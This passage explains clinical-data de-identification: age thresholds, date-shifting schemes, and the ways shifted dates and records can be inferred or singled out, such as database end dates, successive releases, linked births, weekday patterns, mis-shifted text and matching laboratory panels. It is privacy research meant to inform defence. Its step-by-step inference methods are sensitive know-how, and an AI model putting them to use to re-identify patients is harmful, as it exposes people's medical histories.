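A data holder can instead obscure everyone's age by shifting the birth date by an extra random amount. Yperman, Popescu and colleagues (2022) did this for 963 patients of a Belgian clinic in *Motor evoked potentials for multiple sclerosis, a multiyear follow-up dataset*. They first moved each patient's birth date by the same amount as the measurement dates, which kept the age correct, and then moved it again by a random amount of up to five years in either direction. A patient of 49 could appear to be any age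 from 44 to 54, while the time between visits stayed exact. An outside company assessed the risk of re-identification and found the protections sufficient for public release.

The extra shift protects patients of all ages, whereas a cap does nothing for a patient of 60. The shift works less well for the very old, because a patient who appears to be 104 must be at least 99, and few people are that old. This matters little for the multiple sclerosis data, in which the average age at a visit was 49, but a general hospital would probably need a cap as well.

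### Whether 90 is still the right threshold

More Americans now live past 90 than when Congress passed HIPAA in 1996. Moffatt and Leshin, who work for the health data company Datavant, therefore asked whether the cap could be higher. Their study, published in *JMIR Formative Research* in March 2024, used US census counts by state, sex and single year of age to compare 2010 with a 1990 baseline.

They assumed that the people who set the threshold had looked at the 1990 census and accepted a group of 1.02 million people aged 90 or older as large enough. They then looked for the highest starting age that would keep the 2010 group at least that large. By 2010, the number of people aged 90 or older had risen by about 84%, to 1.87 million. More than 1.02 million people were 92 or older, but fewer were 93 or older, so the category could start at 92 instead of 90 and still be as large as in 1990.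 Researchers would gain exact ages for patients aged 90 and 91.

The threshold could rise further for women, because more of them reach these ages. In 1990 there were 244,000 men aged 90 or older. Moffatt and Leshin argue that if a group of that size was acceptable for men, it should be acceptable for women too. In 2010 the threshold that kept the group at least this large was 92 for men and 95 for women.

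They also see a strong case for a threshold of 93 when a data set names the patient's state. Alaska had the fewest people aged 90 or older in both 1990 and 2010, with 358 and 1,438. The paper reports that this age group grew by at least 134% in every state, which is impossible if the national increase was 84%. The state figures would make sense if they were the 2010 counts as percentages of the 1990 counts. Nebraska's increase, the smallest, would then be 34% rather than 134%.

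On that reading, even a threshold of 92 would probably leave Nebraska with a smaller group than in 1990. The national counts imply that at least 30% of people aged 90 or older were 90 or 91, and a 34% increase followed by a 30% loss would leave the group about 6% smaller than it began. Moffatt and Leshin could fairly reply that a group's size matters more than its growth, and that if 358 people were enough in Alaska, Nebraska's much larger group is enough too.

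The baseline is the weakest part of the argument, because the study infers from the date of the law that its drafters relied on the 1990 count. Census ages for very old people can also be wrong, and the study did not examine ethnic groups, whose life expectancies differ. National counts are also of limited use for judging the risk in one hospital's database, because someone who knows that Beth Israel Deaconess treated a patient of 92 has to consider only the hospital's patients of that age.

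Moffatt and Leshin recommend reviewing the threshold after each census, but the 2020 census is harder to use. The Census Bureau added random variation to the counts to protect privacy, which can matter in small areas, and the pandemic disrupted data collection. For counts with such variation, Moffatt and Leshin suggest using a cautiously low estimate of the group's size. If the threshold changed regularly, users would also have to check which cap applied to each data set.

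Only HHS can change the Safe Harbor age threshold, but an expert working under Expert Determination can approve a higher one if the overall risk stays very small. Moffatt and Leshin suggest, for example, that a data holder who wants to keep exact ages up to 92 could merge neighbouring three-digit ZIP areas so that more people share each combination of age and place.

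## How a hidden date can be inferred

A patient's offset stays secret only if nothing else in the database reveals it. A single real date, whether left in a note or inferred by a reader, can undo the shift for a whole record. This restores details that the data holder meant to hide, though it does not name the patient.

The wider the range of the offsets, the more there is to infer. *The Detection of Date Shifting in Real-World Data* (Evans, London and Palchuk, 2023) found shifted dates at 28 of 71 US healthcare organisations, and the organisations confirmed the finding. A quarter of the 28 moved dates by no more than seven days, and about a fifth by up to 365. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* (2026) used records with dates moved back by 1 to 31 days, so a reader who knows that rule can already place every event within a month.

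### The ends of the database

When offsets run up to about a year, the first and last dates in a database can reveal much more than the shifting rule alone. In *Preserving temporal relations in clinical data while maintaining privacy*, Hripcsak, Mirhaji and colleagues (2016) give the example of a database that closes on December 31, 2014. The holder moves each patient's dates forward by 1 to 366 days, so the latest possible shifted date is January 1, 2016. Only an event on the closing day, moved by the full 366 days, can receive that date. A reader who sees it in a patient's record therefore knows that the patient's offset is 366 days.

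Patient A's dates are shifted forward by 300 days, so events on March 1 and November 1, 2014 appear as December 26, 2014 and August 28, 2015. The reader knows that nothing in the database happened after December 31, 2014. August 28, 2015 is 240 days after that cutoff, so the offset must be at least 240 days. The second event therefore took place between August 27 and December 31, 2014, which leaves 127 possible days instead of 366.

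A reader who does not know the closing date can estimate it from the latest shifted date in the file. This works exactly if at least one patient is in patient B's position. If each patient has one event a year, the chance that it falls on the last day is 1/366, and the chance of the largest offset is also 1/366. For *n* patients, the probability of at least one such case is

1 − (1 − (1/366)²)<sup>*n*</sup>

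The chance that the latest date reaches the limit is over 50% for 100,000 patients and over 99.9% for a million. In a smaller database, the latest date will usually fall a little short of the limit, so the reader's estimate will be slightly off.

Moving dates backward does not prevent the inference, because the records with the latest shifted dates have the smallest offsets. The inference depends on a shared closing date. Hripcsak and colleagues note that it fails for a single release if the data holder added patients one at a time over a long period.

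### New events in each update

Regular updates can reveal dates even when a database contains none. Suppose patient A returns to hospital on January 15, 2015, and the database's holder publishes a new version at the end of each month. The January version has an event that the December version lacked, so the event probably happened in January. If the database records only elapsed time and patient A's record began on January 1, 2010, the new event appears at day 1,840. A reader who places that event in January 2015 can date the whole record to within 31 days.

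Further visits narrow the range. If patient A returns 77 days later and that visit first appears in the April version, the earlier visit must have been between January 14 and February 12, which are 77 days before April 1 and April 30. Only January 14 to 31 fits both versions, which reduces the possible days from 31 to 18.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) adds about two million de-identified notes a month to a collection for its own researchers, according to *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023). UCSF moves each patient's dates back by 1 to 365 days. In principle, someone who kept successive copies of the collection could compare them to date many new notes to within a month.

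*TIDE 2.0* describes a partial remedy in which a hospital can produce each release under a new secret key. This changes the patient numbers and offsets, so nobody can use them to tell which events are new, but researchers also cannot follow a patient from one release to the next. The clinical values stay the same, so someone may still be able to match the records by their contents.

The order of records can also show which are recent. If a hospital numbers its patients as they arrive, someone who knows the date of one record can estimate the dates of its neighbours. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* (2025) describes replacing participant numbers with scrambled codes and sorting the tables by those codes. MIMIC-IV avoids the problem by giving patients random numbers (Johnson et al.).

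### People who share an event

A birth appears in both the mother's record and the baby's. If the database links the two people but shifts their dates by separate offsets, the gap between the two shifted dates of the birth equals the difference between the offsets.

Suppose the offsets run from 1 to 366 and the birth appears 300 days later in the baby's record than in the mother's. The baby's offset is 300 larger than the mother's and cannot exceed 366, so the mother's offset must be between 1 and 66. Most pairs narrow the range less, because two random offsets differ by about 122 days on average, which leaves 244 possibilities.

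Hripcsak and colleagues advise holders to delete such links or give both people the same offset. A shared offset is easy to arrange for a newborn but harder for an organ donor and recipient who each had a record before the transplant, because the holder cannot safely change an offset it has already used. Deleting the link may be wise anyway, since family and donor relationships make people easier to identify even without dates.

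### Shift and Truncate

Hripcsak and colleagues proposed a method called Shift and Truncate to prevent inference from the ends of a database and from updates. The holder first chooses *m*, the number of days within which each real date should stay hidden, such as 366. For each patient, the holder draws an offset *r* from 1 to *m*, with every value equally likely. An event on day *x* then gets the shifted date *y* = *x* + *r*. If the original data run from day *a* to day *b*, the holder releases the event only if

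*a* + *m* ≤ *y* ≤ *b*

and otherwise deletes it. For data from January 1, 2007 to January 1, 2015, this keeps shifted dates from January 2, 2008 to January 1, 2015. At each update *b* moves forward, and events that were previously too late enter the database. With monthly updates, patient A's three events would appear as follows.

| Real date | Shifted date | First release that includes the event |
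|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2014 | December 26, 2014 | December 31, 2014 |
| November 1, 2014 | August 28, 2015 | August 31, 2015 |
| January 15, 2015 | November 11, 2015 | November 30, 2015 |

A reader who sees the third event arrive in November 2015 learns only that it happened within the 366 days before November 11.

The theorem is that no released date *y* lets a reader narrow the real date *x* to fewer than *m* days. Because *x* = *y* − *r*, doing so would also narrow *r* to fewer than *m* values. The reader cannot do that, because the holder drew *r* from all *m* values.

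The last step relies on the deletion rule. Since *y* is at least *a* + *m*, subtracting the largest offset gives a day no earlier than *a*. Since *y* is no later than *b*, subtracting the smallest offset gives a day before *b*. All *m* candidate days therefore fall within the period the data cover, and the reader cannot exclude any of them. Patient A's November event did not meet this condition under simple shifting, because an offset below 240 would have placed the event after the database closed.

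The theorem is about which days are possible, but those days are not necessarily equally likely. If a hospital treated twice as many patients in one month as in another, a reader could still infer that a hidden date more likely falls in the busier month.

The holder must delete the late events entirely. Suppose the December 2014 release included patient A's November event with a blank date, and the August 2015 release filled in August 28, 2015. The reader would know the event had happened by December 31, 2014, and would again have only 127 candidates. In general, if the shifted date is *k* days past the earlier cut-off, *m* + 1 − *k* offsets remain possible. If *k* equals *m*, the reader knows the offset.

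Test results can also reveal the offset. A tuberculosis culture takes about six weeks to grow. If a sample's shifted date is just before the cut-off and the record already has a positive result, the offset must be about six weeks or more. The holder should limit the record to what the hospital knew at the cut-off. Birth dates are an exception at the start of the database, since most patients were born before it began. For a baby born in the opening period, the database keeps the shifted birth date but omits the record of the delivery stay.

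Each patient loses 366 days of potential data, which is an eighth of the period in an eight-year database. Patient A, with an offset of 300, loses the last 300 days and the first 66. Later updates restore the data the holder deleted from the end, but not the data deleted from the start. Until those updates arrive, researchers see too few recent cases, which is a serious drawback when a new epidemic begins.

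A data holder that releases only the year of each event can avoid deleting any records by updating the database only once a year, because a new event then reveals no more than its year. Researchers would lose the order of events within each year, which Shift and Truncate preserves.

### Offsets of a century

Very long offsets weaken the inference at the ends of a database without removing it. Suppose a database covers 15 years of care and the offsets are spread evenly over 85 years, so the shifted stays span a century. A stay in the last year of that century must have happened in the last year of the database. Only about one stay in 2,550 lands there, because it needs both a late true date and a nearly maximal offset. With offsets of up to a year, about one stay in 30 would land after the database's closing date, which would also place it in the last year.

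The reader also has to know the limits of the offset. *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* gives them, with a minimum of 50 years, and the database's shifted stays run from 2060 to 2120. A stay at the start of that span must have an offset close to the minimum. For MIMIC-III, Johnson and colleagues give only the span of the shifted stays, 2100 to 2200.

Links between people also reveal little about a real date when offsets are this long. The second person's date narrows the range of possible real dates only if one of the two dates lies near an end of the shifted range.

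Updates to a database can reveal roughly when an event happened, because a newly added event is recent whatever its shifted date. MIMIC is less exposed to this than a database with monthly releases because its updates add years of data at a time. If a release adds three years of care, a reader can only place a new stay somewhere in those three years, and MIMIC-IV's anchor year group already gives a range of that width.

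### Weekdays and holidays

Shifted dates may preserve the weekly pattern of the real calendar. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined 75 days of movement data from Japan in which every user shared one hidden calendar. The researchers compared total activity in Nagoya with the known pattern of weekends, public holidays and major disruptions, and found only one period between January 2015 and April 2024 that fitted.

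Giving each patient a separate offset hides the weekly pattern in a hospital's totals, because one patient's weekend lands on another's working day. But a single patient's record can still show one. At Antwerp University Hospital, the *MedDeID* team found that staff had written 91.4% of 4,770 notes between Monday and Friday. Suppose a patient has 60 routine clinic visits, and none appears on a Wednesday or Thursday. Those days are probably the real weekend, with Saturday moved to Wednesday. Only 52 of the offsets from 1 to 366 do that, and gaps at public holidays could reduce the number further.

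The MedDeID team therefore recommends offsets of more than a year in either direction. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover individual offsets from such patterns, since the best fit might be wrong or several offsets might fit equally well. Their objection is reasonable for patients with a few emergency visits, but weaker for someone with years of routine appointments.

### Clues in the medical content

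Hripcsak and colleagues acknowledge that no form of date shifting, including theirs, hides the clues in the medical content. Influenza is more likely in winter and boating accidents in summer, and a prescription for a new drug cannot predate the drug. Evans and colleagues describe a more precise clue, the jump in hydroxychloroquine use in many US databases after March 19, 2020, when President Trump promoted it as a treatment for COVID-19. A record that shows hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 therefore probably dates from around that time.

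Changes in diagnosis coding can narrow the range of possible dates, however long the offset is. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes on October 1, 2015. The invented patient whose two admissions were 312 days apart might have ICD-9 codes for the first and ICD-10 codes for the second. Ignoring the few days between admission and discharge, the first admission must fall between November 23, 2014 and September 30, 2015. This leaves 312 of the 1,096 days in the patient's anchor year group, 2014–2016. If that admission was for influenza, the likely range shrinks to about five months.

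Such clues are not always reliable. Some hospitals adopted the new codes late, and others translated their old ones. Seasonal illnesses also vary in how much they reveal. When Evans and colleagues tested ways to detect shifted dates across whole databases, sunburn and influenza had correlations of 0.71 and 0.69 with actual date shifting, compared with only 0.20 for upper respiratory infections in general.

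Clues about the year are most revealing when date shifting preserves the weekday and season. Under MIMIC-II's rule, a shifted date matches only about one real day in each year, so someone who learns the year can nearly work out the day. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008) gives the example of a note reading "CABG 1996", which reveals the year of a heart bypass operation and greatly reduces the number of patients the note could describe. The MIMIC-II text software described in the paper replaced years as well as full dates, although HIPAA allows years to remain. Language models can also estimate a note's year and month from its wording.

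Medical knowledge can undo other kinds of masking too. Zhang, O'Neill and colleagues (2012), in *No Silver Bullet*, studied one state's hospital discharge file, in which officials had hidden some fields. The researchers recovered the hospital in 616 of the 1,098 records where it was missing. They also used what each diagnosis group implies to infer the sex of 796 patients and exact ages for 64 patients. They did not need to know who the patients were.

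### Sample dates as a guide to admission

A real date outside the hospital's database can also expose a shifted one. Laboratories that publish the genetic sequence of a patient's virus or bacterium often include the sample's collection date. Shean and Greninger (2018), in *Private collection*, measured how closely this date matched the patient's admission date for 271,769 samples tested at the University of Washington between 2010 and 2017.

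The sample and admission dates were identical for 68.8% of samples. This share was higher for outpatients (96.5%) and in the emergency department (86.7%). In both settings, more than 99% of samples were taken within a day of admission, which for an outpatient means the start of the visit. Among patients already in hospital, the dates were identical for only 22.0% of bacterial and fungal samples and 15.4% of viral ones, though more than 70% of inpatient samples were taken within a week of admission. Dates were hardest to infer in intensive care, where 36.3% of samples were taken within a day of admission.

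Shean and Greninger excluded about 5% of the original samples, including those with a sample date outside the patient's stay. This may have raised the same-day share, but not by much. Even if none of the excluded samples had matched on the day, the overall share would still have been about 65%.

The study measured how well one date predicts another. Its authors did not try to identify anyone, and they note that their results do not show whether the patients are identifiable. Before using a published sample date against a shifted record, someone would have to establish that the two belong to the same patient. The authors' own laboratory publishes only the year.

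If a data holder hides a patient's admission date but leaves the sample date in place, a reader can still closely estimate the admission date. *How to conduct an individual participant data meta-analysis*, a guide for researchers who pool patient data, calls such dates "connected" and suggests giving them as days from a reference date, such as admission.

### Software that shifts the wrong text

UCSF's software finds dates in notes, fills in any missing part with a default value and applies the patient's offset. It then prints only the parts that were in the original. In *Nonspecific deidentification of date-like text in deidentified clinical notes enables reidentification*, Alexander and Beatty (2022) found that UCSF's process also shifted text that only looked like a date. For certain patients, this exposed every date in the record, including the date of birth.

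Suppose a hospital's notes always give the normal breathing rate as 12-20 breaths a minute. The de-identification software mistakes this for December 20, moves it back 45 days and prints 11-05. A reader who knows the usual range can find the offset by counting the days between the two dates. The reader doesn't need to know the year because the offset is less than a year. If the offset were a century, the reader would learn the day and month of each event but not the year. MIMIC-IV avoids this problem by replacing flagged text with underscores.

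Alexander and Beatty found a case where changing too much text put privacy at risk, though developers often assume that it only loses clinical detail. Leaving part of a date unchanged can also be risky. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (2026) describes software that converts dates to days from a baseline. Most of the software's date errors were missed dates without a year, and its developers argue that a surviving "1 January" cannot reveal the baseline. This is true of the phrase alone, but if the report also gives the same event as a number of days from the baseline, a reader can work out the baseline's day and month.

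An ordinary audit may not detect a fault like UCSF's. An outside company searched ten million of UCSF's notes for more than 70 million known identifiers, and by the final version it found none outside the date category. A wrongly shifted breathing rate contains no real identifier, so this kind of search would miss it. The auditors assessed dates separately, using public information that included social media posts, and estimated that less than 0.025% of patients were at risk of re-identification, or fewer than about 690 of UCSF's 2.76 million. The estimate covers patients who might be identified, so it does not show how many offsets a reader could recover. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that they were still working on errors in which the software mistook numeric ranges for dates.

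## How far date shifting lowers the chance of singling out a patient

A shifted record may be the only one that fits what an attacker knows, even if nobody can work out the patient's offset. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in records from the 38 Greater Paris University Hospitals. The data cover 3,950,145 stays by 1,938,898 patients between August 2017 and April 2024.

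The simulated attacker is a researcher with legitimate access to shifted records, or someone who has stolen a researcher's login. The attacker knows the target's sex, dates of birth and death, admission and discharge dates, and the hospitals visited. They know the shifting method and the largest possible offset, but not the target's own offset. An attack succeeds if only one record is compatible with all of this. Cohen and colleagues call such a record re-identified, but they measured uniqueness and attached no names to records.

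### One offset or several

The team compared three schemes. The Base scheme shifts all of a patient's dates by one random offset, as MIMIC does. The Birth scheme also shifts the birth date by a further random amount. The Hospital Stay scheme shifts the birth date, the date of death and each stay by separate offsets, so each stay keeps its length but the gaps between stays change. Offsets can move dates forward or backward, and the team tried maximum shifts of 0, 7, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 days.

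An invented patient, born on May 14, 1961, shows the difference. He has three stays in 2019, and the maximum shift is 100 days.

| | Real dates | One offset (+64 days) | Separate offsets (+64, −20 and +15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay A, 3 nights | January 8–11 | March 13–16 | March 13–16 |
| Stay B, 11 nights | February 27–March 10 | May 2–13 | February 7–18 |
| Stay C, 2 nights | September 29–October 1 | December 2–4 | October 14–16 |
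| Gap between A and B | 47 days | 47 days | B now comes before A |
| Gap between B and C | 203 days | 203 days | 238 days |

Shifting every date in the record by the same offset preserves the three stays of 3, 11 and 2 nights and the gaps of 47 and 203 days between them. An attacker who knows the real dates can search the shifted records for that pattern, however large the offset. If each gap were equally likely to be any length from 1 to 365 days, the chance that another patient with three stays had the same two gaps would be 1 in 133,225, even before the attacker compared the lengths of stay.

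A maximum shift of 100 days in either direction allows 201 offsets, including zero. If all of a patient's dates shift by the same offset, the shifted record can take only 201 forms, however many stays it has. With a separate offset for each of three stays, it can take 201³, or about 8.1 million. As a result, far more patients have records that could be mistaken for that patient's.

Even a single stay can be distinctive under the Base scheme, which preserves the patient's exact age at admission. The invented patient was 21,058 days old at his first. The Paris patients averaged only about two stays each, so exact age probably accounts for much of their uniqueness. The Birth scheme hides the exact age but leaves the gaps between stays unchanged.

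Replacing dates with elapsed time has the same weakness. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) describe how they prepared insurance claims from 113,000 Californian patients for a public prediction contest. The file gave the number of days since each patient's first claim of the year, but the team still treated that number and the length of each hospital stay as quasi-identifiers.

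### Access times uniqueness

An attacker can single out a patient only if the patient's record is among those the attacker can see. Cohen and colleagues therefore write the chance of success as

P(success) = P(access) × P(unique | cohort)

The cohort is the group of patients whose records the user receives. P(access) is the chance that the target is in it, and P(unique | cohort) is the share of the cohort's records that are unique. The formula splits the second factor of the earlier risk equation, the chance that an attempt succeeds, into parts.

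In the team's random-target scenario, the attacker seeks a patient chosen at random from the whole database and does not know whether that patient is in the cohort. P(access) is then the cohort size divided by the database size. The table shows the calculation for the smallest and largest cohorts in the study, assuming that 94% of records are unique in both.

| Patients in the cohort | P(access) | Uniqueness | Chance of success |
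|---|---|---|---|
| 3,580 | 0.18% | 94% | 0.17% |
| 1,938,898 | 100% | 94% | 94% |

In the target-in-cohort scenario, the attacker knows that the patient is in the cohort, perhaps because the patient is a colleague who mentioned joining a study. P(access) is then 100%. The patient's record also only needs to stand out among the cohort's 3,580 patients, so the chance of success is at least 94%.

The random-target scenario is stricter because a record must be unique in the whole database. A match that is unique only in a sample may be the wrong person, as with the Cambridge voter list. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) makes this objection to a study of credit card records. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem, but they assume that the attacker can tell which records are unique in the whole database without seeing all of it. They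 based this assumption on earlier statistical work by Rocher and colleagues and did not simulate it.

### What the Paris simulations found

The attacker could single out 94% of patients when dates were not shifted and the whole database was accessible. The other results are medians across studies, schemes and shift sizes, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Records the attacker can see | Randomly chosen target | Target known to be in the cohort |
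|---|---|---|
| Whole database, shifted or not | 86% (68–87%) | The same, since everyone is in it |
| Cohorts with one disease | 0.8% (0.3–1.2%) | 100% (99–100%) |
| All settings together | 0.9% (0.3–9.4%) | 99% (86–100%) |

The Base scheme lowered uniqueness only slightly, whatever the maximum shift. Depending on the size of the shift, the Birth and Hospital Stay schemes cut it to between a half and a quarter of its starting level of 94%, which would leave about 24% to 47% of patients unique. Such large reductions must have been uncommon, because at least 68% of patients were still unique in three quarters of the results for the whole database. They presumably came from the largest shifts, since uniqueness fell as the shifts grew.

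Enlarging only one kind of shift brings diminishing returns. When the team changed only the offset for stays or only the one for birth dates, uniqueness fell roughly with the logarithm of the shift, so going from 100 to 1,000 days lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Shifting both kinds of date by similar amounts worked better than shifting one of them a long way.

Patients aged 90 or older remained the easiest to single out. Uniqueness in this group was 29% above the average for all patients, while among children under 15 it was 54% below. None of the three schemes capped ages, so the finding supports capping ages as well as shifting dates.

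The team also tested whether deleting the riskiest records would solve the problem. Before any shifting, more than 99% of records were in groups of fewer than five that the attacker couldn't tell apart, so deleting every record in a group that small would have removed nearly the whole database. After shifting, the same rule still removed a median of 88% of records.

An older Australian case also suggests that moving dates separately protects patients better than moving them together. In 2016 the government published 30 years of medical bills for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, after moving the dates at random by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) compared mothers born in the same year. They counted two women as indistinguishable if each of one woman's childbirths was within four weeks of the other's corresponding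 childbirth, a test that allows for each date having moved separately.

More than 55,000 mothers were still unique. Shifts of up to 28 days would have left about 30,000 unique, and shifts of up to 90 days just over 9,000. That last figure is a fall of about five-sixths, so Culnane and colleagues understate the benefit when they conclude that larger shifts improve privacy only a little. But they are right that a three-month error would ruin many studies of pregnancy.

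### Fewer patients or better-hidden patients

Cohen and colleagues conclude that data minimisation, which means giving a user only the patients and fields a study needs, protects privacy more than date shifting does. In their random-target results, cohort size explains most of the variation in success. Disease-specific cohorts lowered the median success rate from 86% to 0.8%, a much larger reduction than any shifting scheme achieved.

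However, a small cohort protects only the patients left out of it. If 94% of records are unique, the full database exposes about 1.8 million people to a well-informed attacker, and the smallest cohort exposes about 3,400. That is a large gain for a hospital deciding how much data to release, but the risk to each of those 3,400 patients is as high as before. An attacker could also recognise someone in the cohort by chance, without looking for a particular person. Unlike reducing the cohort, date shifting can make the records in it harder to tell apart.

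A small cohort can make its members stand out more, because it leaves out patients who would have looked the same. Oh, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Privacy Risks of Personal Health Identifiers and Quasi-Identifiers*, measured this effect in synthetic US insurance data. They combined each visit's end date with the patient's birth year, sex, race, ethnicity and state. Among 1.2 million visits, 63% were unique with the full date and less than 0.05% with only the year. In random samples of 1,000 visits, 99.98% were unique with the full date and 86% with only the year.

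Keeping only the year made single visits very hard to pick out in the full data, but Oh and colleagues did not test sequences of visits. A patient with several stays would be easier to pick out.

Cohen and colleagues suggest protecting people inside a cohort by giving researchers records from only a random sample of the patients who qualify. Suppose an attacker knows that a neighbour has pancreatic cancer and was treated in Paris. If the hospital releases the records of every such patient, P(access) is 100%. Releasing a random half lowers P(access) to 50%, so the attacker's chance of success is at most 50%.

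El Emam and colleagues relied on the same uncertainty in 2012. They assumed that contestants could not know whether a given patient was in the file, and used the share of the insurer's patients in the file as the chance of access. They also removed patients with stigmatised or rare conditions and shortened unusually long claims histories. After further changes, they estimated the chance of re-identification at 0.0084, or about one in 119, below their limit of one in 20. The estimate would be too low for any patient an attacker knew to be in the file.

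When a database covers only a sample of the population, a record that matches a known person may belong to someone else. In the Australian data, Culnane and colleagues found one record that fitted a man with a publicly reported case of tuberculosis, and they were fairly confident of the match because the disease is so rare in Australia. National billing statistics then showed four tuberculosis tests among people in his age range in his state in the relevant months, and the match turned out to be false.

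Sampling does not remove the risk for the patients selected, because a correct guess exposes them just as fully. It also leaves researchers with less data, which matters for studying rare diseases and for training some AI models. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data*, advise data holders to consider how much the people in a research file overlap with those in outside sources, and which details the two share.

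The Paris study changed only the number of patients, but a data holder can also remove fields. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, measured the effect of this on records of 43,809 applications for European farm payments. They found that 84.5% of applications were unique with all their general details included, 69.8% with only the payment and the number of land parcels, and 40.9% with the payment alone. Removing fields, unlike reducing the number of patients, makes the people who remain in the data harder to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that uniqueness depended strongly on which details the attacker knew.

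### The cost to six kinds of study

The intervals that single out a patient are often the ones researchers need. To measure how much date shifting changes research results, Cohen and colleagues ran six typical hospital studies on the original and the shifted data. For all but the two epidemic studies, their unreliability score is the average proportional change in the main results, so a score of 0.373 means that the results changed by 37.3% on average.

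The two epidemic studies counted weekly admissions for influenza and for bronchiolitis, a lung infection of young children. Shifts of up to seven days hardly changed the weekly curves. Larger shifts flattened the seasonal peaks under all three schemes, because they spread patients from one busy week over many. Even the Base scheme, which leaves every interval intact, is therefore unsuitable for such research.

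Cohen and colleagues suggest shifting dates by a whole number of years plus a small random amount, which resembles the rule for MIMIC-II. They warn that such shifts could make an epidemic wave appear in years when it did not happen.

Shifting birth dates by up to 1,000 days barely changed the average age in the whole database, because errors in the two directions cancel out. But the same shift seriously distorted the findings in the bronchiolitis cohort, which consists mainly of children.

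The study of all hospital stays also measured readmissions within three months, and a study of weight-loss surgery measured them within 30 days. Shifting both dates by the same amount preserves the time between them, but shifting each separately by up to seven days in either direction could make a return after 25 days look like one after 11 to 39 days.

In the study of survival with pancreatic cancer, the Base and Birth schemes changed the estimated effects of age, sex and treatment by only about 1% with shifts of up to 100 days. Larger shifts pushed some diagnoses and deaths outside the study period. The Hospital Stay scheme also distorted the time between diagnosis and death, so the team advises against it for any survival study.

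The last study used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,998 cancer patients into four groups with similar patterns of care. Under the Base scheme, even shifts of up to 1,000 days left the groups unchanged, with 562, 511, 498 and 427 patients. Under the Birth scheme with the same maximum, the largest group grew to 783 and the smallest shrank to 218. The Hospital Stay scheme raised each group's median gap between stays, from a range of 55–80 days to 237–392 days.

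No single scheme suited all six studies, so Cohen and colleagues recommend choosing one for each project. A researcher who studies only what happens during a stay can use data with a separate offset for each stay, but the same data would be useless for studying readmissions. Choosing a scheme for each project requires the hospital to prepare data for each request, whereas a public database such as MIMIC has to serve every kind of study with one set of dates.

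### How well informed the attacker is

Cohen and colleagues describe their uniqueness figures as lower bounds, because a real attacker might also know about diagnoses or test results. Their description fits an insurer or a colleague at the hospital. A neighbour or a journalist would rarely know the exact dates of every admission and discharge over nearly seven years, so the figures are probably too high for them. A real attacker might also misremember a date, which the simulated one never does, and search for a pattern that is not in the data.

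A few ordinary facts can still narrow the search. Vanessa Teague, who co-wrote the Australian study, looked for herself in the billing data. It contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in both years that she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. When she added her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the two-week shift, no record matched, so she concluded that she was not in the sample. If she had been in it, anyone who knew those birthdays could probably have found her record.

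### What carries over to MIMIC

MIMIC moves dates by a century or more, compared with a maximum of 1,000 days in Paris. But each patient has one offset, so the intervals between their dates don't change, as under the Base scheme. The same applies to *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database*. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* treats shifted dates as pseudonymised, the European term for data that still count as personal for anyone who can reverse the changes. It recommends extra safeguards for patients with many recorded events.

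MIMIC-IV's offsets also hide the date less well than their size suggests, because the anchor year group places each patient's care within about three years, or 1,096 days. A shift of up to 548 days in either direction would give a Paris patient nearly the same range, with 1,097 possible offsets. By this measure, MIMIC-IV falls between the 100-day and 1,000-day settings, and a single offset lowered uniqueness only slightly at both.

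The 94% figure does not apply to MIMIC-IV, which gives age in whole years and no birth date, so an attacker cannot use a patient's exact age in days. This should protect patients about as much as a moderate extra shift under the Birth scheme. Knowing the hospital also doesn't help an attacker single out a patient, since all the records come from the same one.

Other differences make MIMIC-IV patients easier to single out. The database has 223,452 hospitalised patients, about a ninth as many as in Paris, and they average 2.4 stays each rather than two. It also preserves clock times, which the Paris attacker did not use. The Paris results alone do not show which of these effects is larger.

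Approved users can download all of MIMIC-IV, so minimisation does not protect anyone in it. An attacker who knows that a patient was in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2022 can be fairly sure that the patient's record is in the database. This is close to the target-in-cohort scenario, in which the Paris attacker nearly always succeeded.

Changing the dates further would not alter the clinical measurements. The same stay has different record numbers in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, yet *PACT* (2026) reports 1,231 pairs of admissions across the two releases that match exactly on a set of released values.

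## Matching records by laboratory values and images

Date shifting does not alter a blood count or an X-ray, so someone who has a copy of either can use it to look for the rest of the patient's record without using any dates.

### Laboratory panels at the NIH

Around 2011, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was deciding whether to remove dates from the patient data it gives its own researchers. Removing them would make the data less useful, so the NIH wanted to know how much this would improve patients' privacy. Cimino (2012), in *The False Security of Blind Dates*, tested this on NIH laboratory results. The test assumed an attacker who has one set of results with a patient's name on it and searches a large de-identified database for the same values.

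Cimino used two common panels, groups of tests that a laboratory runs together. The first was the blood count, with five results: white cells, red cells, haemoglobin, haematocrit and platelets. The database had 1.62 million of these from 157,932 people. The second was a chemistry panel with seven results, such as sodium, potassium and glucose. There were 2.24 million of these from 184,716 people. Cimino drew 10,000 panels of each kind at random and searched for every record with the same values, using one result, then two, up to the whole panel. The table shows how often a search found only the right patient.

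| Results known | Blood count, no date | Blood count, with date | Chemistry panel, no date | Chemistry panel, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 53.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Two | 8.4% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 57.7% |
| Four | 99.3% | 99.99% | 36.0% | 99.5% |
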